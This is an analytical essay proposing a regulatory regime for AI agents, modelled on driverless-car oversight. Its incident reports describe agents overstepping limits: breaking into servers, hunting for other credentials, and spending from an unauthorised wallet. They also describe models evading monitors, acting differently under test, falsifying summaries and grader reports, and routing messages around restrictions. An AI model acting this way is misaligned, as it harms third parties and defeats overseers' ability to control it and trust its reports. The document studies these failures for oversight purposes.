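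Whatever the main unit, a regulator would also want to count the occasions on which serious harm was possible, just as counting closed freeway lanes is more informative than counting miles. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, a million harmless actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. By the zero-failure rule, those 8,000 show only that fewer than about one irreversible action in 2,700 does harm. (Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the classifying, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.)

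### Why counting incidents isn't enough

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents combines how often a system does harm when people use it, how much they use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. They recommend estimating harm and exposure separately. They prefer official records as a source, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgment. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

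They try the method on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

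The fall in the rate is uncertain because the rate comes from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses in those tests, and they applied that share to every company's chatbot. Dividing the harm by the number of conversations therefore gives the same share again. A regulator would have the same problem if it relied on an agent's developer for the agent's harm rate.

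Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check incident counts against official records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a database built from news reports with California's mandatory collision reports from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

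The number of driverless-car incidents in the news stayed roughly flat over four years, while the number per million test miles fell slightly. That decline is small enough to be chance, and it can be seen only with mileage data. Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That number probably reflects programmers' interest better than it reflects the number of fakes. Researchers won't need such a loose substitute for AI agents if the firms running them keep logs and have to report the totals.

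### Approvals, interruptions and corrections

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention after approving enough of them. People with fewer than 50 sessions turn off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% by 750 sessions.

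Experienced users, however, interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it. According to Anthropic, this is because newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate would then nearly double as users gained experience, even if the agent stayed the same.

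The rate also depends on what counts as a takeover. In the SWE-chat data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%. A company that counted only interruptions would report a takeover rate about one-eleventh as high as a company that counted all of these responses. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 sets of code changes by GitHub's Copilot agent. Those changes may have been good, or people may not have looked at them closely.

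Most interventions have little to do with danger. When Anthropic sorted half a million interruptions by reason, it found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers mainly step in when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Departures from scope are the most relevant to safety, because an agent that does more than anyone asked may delete or publish something.

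A falling intervention rate can be a sign that an agent is improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the SWE-chat data, however, users rejected less of the agent's code even though it had more flaws. They kept 65% of what the agent produced when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. But the code they committed when the agent wrote nearly all of it had about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automatic scanner. Similarly, a safety driver who relaxes may take over less often even though the car is no safer.

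A better count would come from software, which can record every time an agent tries to open a forbidden account or exceed its budget, whether or not the user notices. California's hard-braking reports similarly rely on a car's instruments. Written reasons for human takeovers would still be worth collecting, as they were in California.

### An operating domain for software

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operating domain from cars to AI in general. Khlaaf, who wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use. Aviation authorities don't try to do the equivalent, since they certify a particular aircraft design and not aircraft in general. A company would assess each intended use separately and describe it under five headings:

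- **Application:** the field of work, such as finance or health.
- **Users:** everyone involved, including people whose data the system handles and anyone supervising it.
- **Vector:** the routes by which harm could enter or spread, such as training data, sensors or a connection to other software.
- **Protected characteristics:** traits such as age, race and disability, so that the company checks for harm to particular groups.
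- **Assets:** the data, money, equipment and staff at risk.

The company then searches for hazards under each heading and rates their severity and likelihood. The heading for users is useful because the company must state there what its human supervisor is for. One of the roles Khlaaf lists is "warm body", which would describe a supervisor who approves every request without reading it.

These headings help a company find risks, but some of them make poor boundaries because software can't easily tell, for example, whether a question about a rental contract is office work or legal advice. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, so the description doesn't show whether a use is safe enough. As with cars, the most reliable limits are those that something other than the agent can check.

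### A coding agent with limits

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to fix bugs in its website. Several of the limits on this agent follow the defaults in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they happen.

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reading and editing files in one project, and running its tests | Installing software that the project doesn't already list |
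| Accounts | Its own account, which can change only its own copy of the code | Any other login it finds |
| Data | The shop's code and fictional customer records | Real customer records |
| Spending | $20 of computing per task | Any purchase |
| Actions | Anything the shop can undo | Deleting shared files, changing the live website, sending emails |

Wherever possible, the shop should enforce these limits through the account's permissions instead of telling the agent to obey them. If the account can't open customer records, they are protected even if the agent misreads its instructions. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials without asking.

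Auto mode uses a second model to check actions against limits that require judgment. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of changes doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite their history. The checking model also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which does little harm because the agent can usually find another way.

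The agent also needs an equivalent of pulling over to the kerb. Simply switching it off may do damage if it is halfway through a change. The shop could use this rule:

1. Before each task, a separate program saves a version of the code that passes its tests.
2. The agent starts no new action once it reaches its spending limit, has three actions refused in a row, loses access to a tool or receives an order to stop.
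3. It has 60 seconds to finish or undo the action in progress.
4. The separate program then cuts off the agent's account, sets the unfinished work aside, restores the saved version and sends an employee a list of what the agent did.

Suppose the agent has to change 12 files to replace the shop's payment software, and it runs out of money after seven. The half-changed code wouldn't work. Under the rule, the project returns to its earlier state, and an employee can decide whether to continue from the seven finished files. Customers notice nothing because the agent never had access to the live website.

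Auto mode also stops after three consecutive refusals, or 20 in total, and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the process. Ending the process prevents further harm, but it can leave unfinished work for someone else to sort out, like a car that halts in a live lane.

The rule works only if the shop can undo everything the agent does. An agent that pays suppliers can't take back a transfer, so its owner should put the payment at the end of the task and require approval for it. The agent could then stop at any earlier point without leaving a payment half made.

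### 300,000 clean tasks

Suppose the agent's developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one task in 100,000 includes a harmful action. Under the zero-failure rule, the upper bound after n tasks without harm is 3/n, so the developer needs 300,000 such tasks. A single shop that gives its agent 20 tasks a day would take 41 years to run that many, while a developer whose customers run 100,000 tasks a day would take three days.

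That is much easier than driving 275 million miles, but it assumes that somebody notices every harmful action. If reviewers notice only a share d of them, the requirement becomes:

clean tasks needed = 3 / (highest acceptable rate × d)

If reviewers notice one in ten harmful actions, the developer needs 3 million tasks. A miss rate of 17%, like that of Anthropic's checking model, would raise the requirement only to about 361,000. A developer that knows its miss rate can therefore correct for it fairly easily, but d is usually unknown. A developer can plant harmful actions in the records and see how many its reviewers find, but this measures detection only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

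Harm from software can also take a long time to appear. A car crash is over in seconds, while a security hole in the shop's website might go unnoticed until a thief uses it a year later. Last week's 300,000 tasks may seem harmless only because there hasn't been enough time for problems to appear.

Even a careful developer can miss serious incidents in its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three in which they had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked some transcripts, and that a fourth break-in, from January, was discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first search left out records that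 mattered, so reading the selected ones more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Noticing harm may become harder still. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

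AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

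### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Human drivers provide a benchmark for robotaxis. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how many harmful actions human programmers take per 100,000 tasks, so the target in the shop example is arbitrary. The SWE-chat data are a partial substitute. In them, code written almost entirely by agents had about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. But people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves, and a vulnerability flagged by a scanner may not lead to a break-in. Companies could build a better benchmark from their own records of outages, mistaken deletions and payments to the wrong account.

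Attackers are a more basic problem because the zero-failure rule assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. An attacker looks for an unusual task that makes the agent fail, then repeats it. One common method is prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. An agent could complete 300,000 ordinary tasks safely and still obey the first well-written injection. Mengesha and colleagues found that their own method couldn't classify the trend in cyberattacks, partly because failed attacks go unreported. Paying skilled attackers to try, and recording how long they take and what they could reach, would be more informative. Attackers would gain little from the shop's agent, because it has no access to real customer records.

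A third difficulty is that an agent's tasks, like a robotaxi's miles, aren't independent. Khlaaf argues that software doesn't fail at random as a worn part does, because a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. The zero-failure rule can still work if those conditions turn up at random among the tasks, but not if they arrive for everyone at once, for example when a popular program changes and every customer's agent mishandles the new version on the same morning. Robotaxi fleets share code too, but they grow one car at a time, while a developer can give a new agent to all its customers overnight.

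A developer can release a new version to a few customers first as a precaution, but this slows down the gathering of evidence. If 1% of the customers in the earlier example get the new version, they run 1,000 tasks a day and take 300 days to reach 300,000, by which time many versions would be obsolete. The developer also can't count on earlier versions' records, because behavior can change between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that gave two successive Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

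### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In the same experiment, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the effect is real, an inspector who tested only with that line included would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five. Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests, but engineers had to write that deception into the software, whereas a model can develop something similar without anyone intending it.

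Suspicion of this kind is now common. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, though it didn't necessarily behave differently in all of them. Anthropic's audit found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and nobody can correct the test results without that information.

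A model can also mistake real life for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. Good behavior should be interpreted more cautiously, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for that reason.

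Records of real work are therefore better evidence than staged tests, provided that monitors can follow what the agent is doing. One way is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but models can increasingly reason without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Tight permissions make both more likely, because an agent that can't open customer records with its own account would need several extra steps to steal them, and each step gives a monitor another chance to catch it.

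## What would a validation regime for AI agents require?

Rules for AI agents have to cover development as well as products on sale. In California, a company testing an unfinished robotaxi needs a permit and a trained person at the wheel. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing unfinished agents that could reach the live internet. One of them broke into an Australian government server, and the company seems not to have noticed for weeks.

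### The rules that exist in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers must tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, covering injuries and deaths caused by stolen models or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

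The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

An agent that reads program files on a statistics server and hurts nobody probably meets neither definition. NHTSA's order would be similarly narrow if it covered only the worst crashes. SB 53 does cover models that aren't on sale, because developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

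A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this has become licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. AI developers have no published equivalent of California's test-mile requirement for robotaxis, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

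Developers publish some safety arguments voluntarily. In 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Few companies building agents were this open. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the first AI Agent Index, a database of 67 agents. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an outside safety evaluation. The next edition, published in early 2026, covered 30 agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them.

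### OpenAI's 19 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it will report cases where its models act against their instructions or developers' wishes.

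Under OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework, any employee can flag a case, and employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, have no fixed deadline.

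*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included the question of permission but ended with the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". The payment was on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

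These descriptions are more informative than most of California's old disengagement reports. But OpenAI decides what to publish, just as robotaxi companies decided which takeovers counted. In May, its agents made about 15,000 edits to a German wiki, using it as a message board for getting around restrictions. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet, and that OpenAI already knew about the incident but had declined to disclose it.

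The figure of nineteen also doesn't count everyone affected. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of that activity may have been trivial, and one incident can affect several organizations. Outsiders can't tell, because the published cases don't include a list of the unpublished ones.

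### What faster reporting would have changed in Australia

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

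| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the server | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
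| 23 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 96 |

NHTSA gives companies five days to report a serious crash. OpenAI took four weeks after recording the breach to tell the government about the hole the agent had used. A five-day deadline would have required it to report 24 days sooner, by 17 August, and SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required it to report 14 days sooner. The delay mattered because the agent had needed no password, so anyone else who found the same hole could have used it.

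OpenAI did not discover the breach of Australian government websites for 54 days, and found it only after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review its records. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery could not have shortened that delay. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff at once. If that is right, better monitoring would have saved more time than a reporting law.

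OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give the government a full account, and it apologized for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A better approach, used in crash reporting, is to send a short first report and follow it with updates. The government also lost time. Its staff took a day and a half to notice the email and another week to tell the Prime Minister's office. A staffed contact point for AI incidents would cheaply prevent much of that delay.

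Companies also have to report candidly, as the Cruise case showed. OpenAI left out the activity involving the health institute because it "seemed consistent with public access", although Information Age describes it as a failed attempt to get non-public data. A useful rule would require companies to report near misses such as failed break-ins.

### Where an agent may act, and when it may act alone

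Any system that belongs to somebody else is an agent's closest equivalent to a public road. The developer should therefore declare an operating domain before a training run as well as before a product launch, listing the networks, accounts and tools the agent may use and how much it may spend. As in the coding-agent example, software outside the agent should enforce the list. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in its research environments and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead.

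Writing the list would take little work, since Waymo's declared domain fills less than two pages. The larger drawback is that agents would be less useful, because an agent that sees only stored pages can't practice booking a flight on a live site. Companies could game the requirement by declaring almost everything, and Waymo's domain is already nearly that broad. A regulator could discourage this by asking for separate evidence on each kind of access. It would also have to check for leaks, since OpenAI's models used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be isolated.

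AI agents should get permission to act alone in stages, as driverless cars do in California. An agent might begin with a person approving every consequential action, then do reversible work alone, and only later make payments or delete records. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates sandboxed research, internal deployment and external deployment, but OpenAI decides when a model moves to the next stage. The developer's own decision is probably enough for most office work, but where agents handle payments, medical records or power grids, a public agency should approve each step after an outside evaluator has checked the evidence.

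The supervised stage could be expensive. If a person spent two minutes checking each of the 300,000 tasks in the earlier coding-agent example, the work would take 10,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $50 an hour. A large developer could afford this but a small shop couldn't, so the developer should do the main test for each kind of use, and customers could run their own short trial. California takes a similar approach to truck miles driven in other states.

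A company could pass by choosing easy tasks or by hiring supervisors who approve everything. Uber's crash in Tempe showed that a supervisor adds little safety when nobody checks that the person is paying attention. An evaluator can test supervisors by planting harmful actions among the tasks and counting how many they stop. A new model version should also return to the supervised stage for a while, which California doesn't require when a robotaxi company updates its software.

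### Reports and the logs behind them

An incident report for an AI agent should give the model version, the task, the agent's permissions, what it accessed, and when the company found out. The report should come with figures on how much the agent was used, so that outsiders can calculate incident rates. They can't do this for driverless cars from the federal crash reports alone.

An incident rate depends heavily on the measure of exposure. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, but many of them may have had no way to reach anyone else's system. Counting them all would make even 100 affected organizations look negligible. Runs with live internet access would be a better denominator.

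Large developers and the firms that run agents for many customers should report to one national agency, which would publish the totals. Complying with NHTSA's order takes each named company about 180 hours of paperwork a year. Reporting on agents might take longer at first, since no standard form exists, but it would still cost little compared with training a model.

If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Each report should therefore state what share of runs the company monitored and how many of the violations planted as a test its monitors caught. In response to its incidents, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic.

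Investigators also need the original records, as the Benavides and Cruise cases showed. Developers should have to keep logs of agents' actions and any written reasoning for a fixed period. They could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone edited it.

Storage isn't a serious obstacle. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Keeping all of it would cost about $1 million a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, and archive storage would be much cheaper. Privacy is a harder problem because logs of deployed agents contain customers' emails and files. The company could encrypt the logs and open them only for an investigation.

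A fingerprint doesn't help if the log was false from the start, and agents may falsify it themselves. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model, summarizing its own work, had written instructions to ignore developer messages. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Separate software therefore has to write the log and store it where no agent can change it.

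### Restricting one use, and proving a repair

Regulators of AI agents need the power to restrict some uses of a system without stopping others, as California did when it took Waymo off freeways but let its city rides continue. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June was much less selective, because it removed two entire models. An agency with more targeted powers could order a developer to switch off payments or live web access for one model version while customers kept using it to write code.

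The developer would carry out such an order, since it controls the model's tools. Developers can already intervene in individual cases. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can stop an agent's conversation when it detects a possible problem, and warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The main drawback of a restriction is that it stops useful work. A company might evade the order by relabelling the forbidden use or offering it through another tool, so the order should name the action, such as "send money", instead of the product.

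A company should then have to prove that its fix works before the restriction ends. Waymo's return to freeways showed that a few months without incident are weak evidence of this. In OpenAI's case, cutting off the live internet is only a restriction. It keeps agents away from other people's servers but doesn't show that they have stopped trying to break in.

Before agents regain live access, an outside evaluator could build copies of the Medicare server and similar sites, then run the same research task with different obstacles. If an agent completed 1,000 varied runs without a break-in, the zero-failure rule would put the break-in rate below about 0.3%. The work might take a few engineers several weeks. The developer could game the test by training its agent on the copies, so the evaluator would need to keep some of them secret. Agents that suspect they are being tested may also behave better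 than usual, so live access should return gradually and under close monitoring.

### Who investigates?

The NTSB, an independent agency, investigated the Tempe crash. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. The fullest account of the Cruise crash, by contrast, came from the company's own lawyers.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, will publish an independent report. A group of evaluators has also written AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI. It requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing the flaws they find. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, the evaluator Transluce warns developers early about serious flaws when that would reduce harm, but remains free to publish.

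These are good arrangements, but evaluators can see internal records only if the company lets them. A company that wanted a favorable report could limit the logs it shared or the questions it answered. A public board with the power to demand records would remove that choice. The NTSB covers aircraft, ships, trains, pipelines and roads with roughly 400 people, so a board that investigated a few AI cases a year could be far smaller. The board's hardest task would be hiring people who could otherwise work for the companies under investigation.

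### Should regulators wait for harm?

R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, argues that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should dictate the rules. Frazier and Thierer blame safety advocates for the failure of two federal driverless-car bills in 2017. They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, but concede that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models.

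Their account overstates the harm done by the bills' failure. In 2017 no company was ready to run a large driverless service, and even now Waymo's fleet is too small to prevent many deaths. But their general point about delay is sound, and the known damage from agents so far is modest. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable" but said it had led to no broader compromise of the country's network. Requiring a strict permit for every agent would certainly cause delay, in order to prevent harm that has mostly not occurred.

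In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, argues that companies will cut corners to get products out quickly unless governments regulate them and industry standards are clear. Cummings therefore wants agencies to set operating boundaries and issue permits, but opposes a ban or even a pause. Cummings also warns that American agencies lack people who understand the technology well enough to do this.

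Uber put a single driver, who was distracted, in charge of an immature car, and OpenAI admitted to Axios that it had lacked sufficient security controls. Both cases support Cummings, but companies don't always cut corners. Aurora postponed its truck launch to finish its safety work, and in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users.

The two positions are closer on reporting than on permits. Rules based on real-world results require someone to collect them, and the public now depends mainly on what companies volunteer. OpenAI's agents also entered the Australian websites during training and evaluation, the stage that Frazier and Thierer want states to leave alone. If Congress followed their advice without passing a federal reporting law, it could remove SB 53's duty to report.

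The disagreement over permits depends on how bad the first serious failure is likely to be. Waiting for evidence before requiring a permit is reasonable when early failures are small and reversible, as a coding mistake in a private copy of a website usually is. It is a poor policy for an agent that controls a power grid or moves large sums, because the first failure could be the disaster the rule was meant to prevent. That is the reason for requiring outside approval only for a few high-stakes uses.

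### There is no single road

A driverless car has to use public roads, so a state can stop it there. An agent can run on a company's own computers, a rented cloud server or a laptop, and act through thousands of websites. Regulators would have to apply controls in several places, each of which misses something:

| Where the control is | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training runs, and all use of a model it hosts | Copies of a model that people have already downloaded |
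| Platform, such as a cloud host or payment service | Agents that run on it or act through it | Agents on private computers or other platforms |
| Account | One agent's access to particular data or money | Stolen logins, and break-ins that need no login |

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to link these controls. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them, disclosing information including the training data, safety tests and known risks. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers must check that a worker is allowed to work. If the government suspended a registration, those customers would have to stop using the model, perhaps within minutes if their software checked its status with every request. Hadfield also wants autonomous agents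 to be registered and identifiable, and points out that every car already has a unique identification number.

Registration would be relatively cheap because it doesn't require a company to pass any test. It would also reach foreign developers, who would need it to sell to American businesses. But a check at the point of sale would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was using its own agent and nobody had bought it. A control on accounts would not have stopped it either, because the agent got in without an account. The developer was the only party in the table that could have stopped that agent. This is a strong argument for extending registration to any internal model with live internet access.

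By contrast, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can download a copy, run it and remove its safeguards. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it uses such a model only internally, and a criminal wouldn't check. Platform and account restrictions can still block some actions by agents that use these models, but beyond that the only protection is the security of the systems they attack. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented a lot of the recent incidents. Requiring permits for agents wouldn't fix a vulnerability in a government server, which a person could also exploit.
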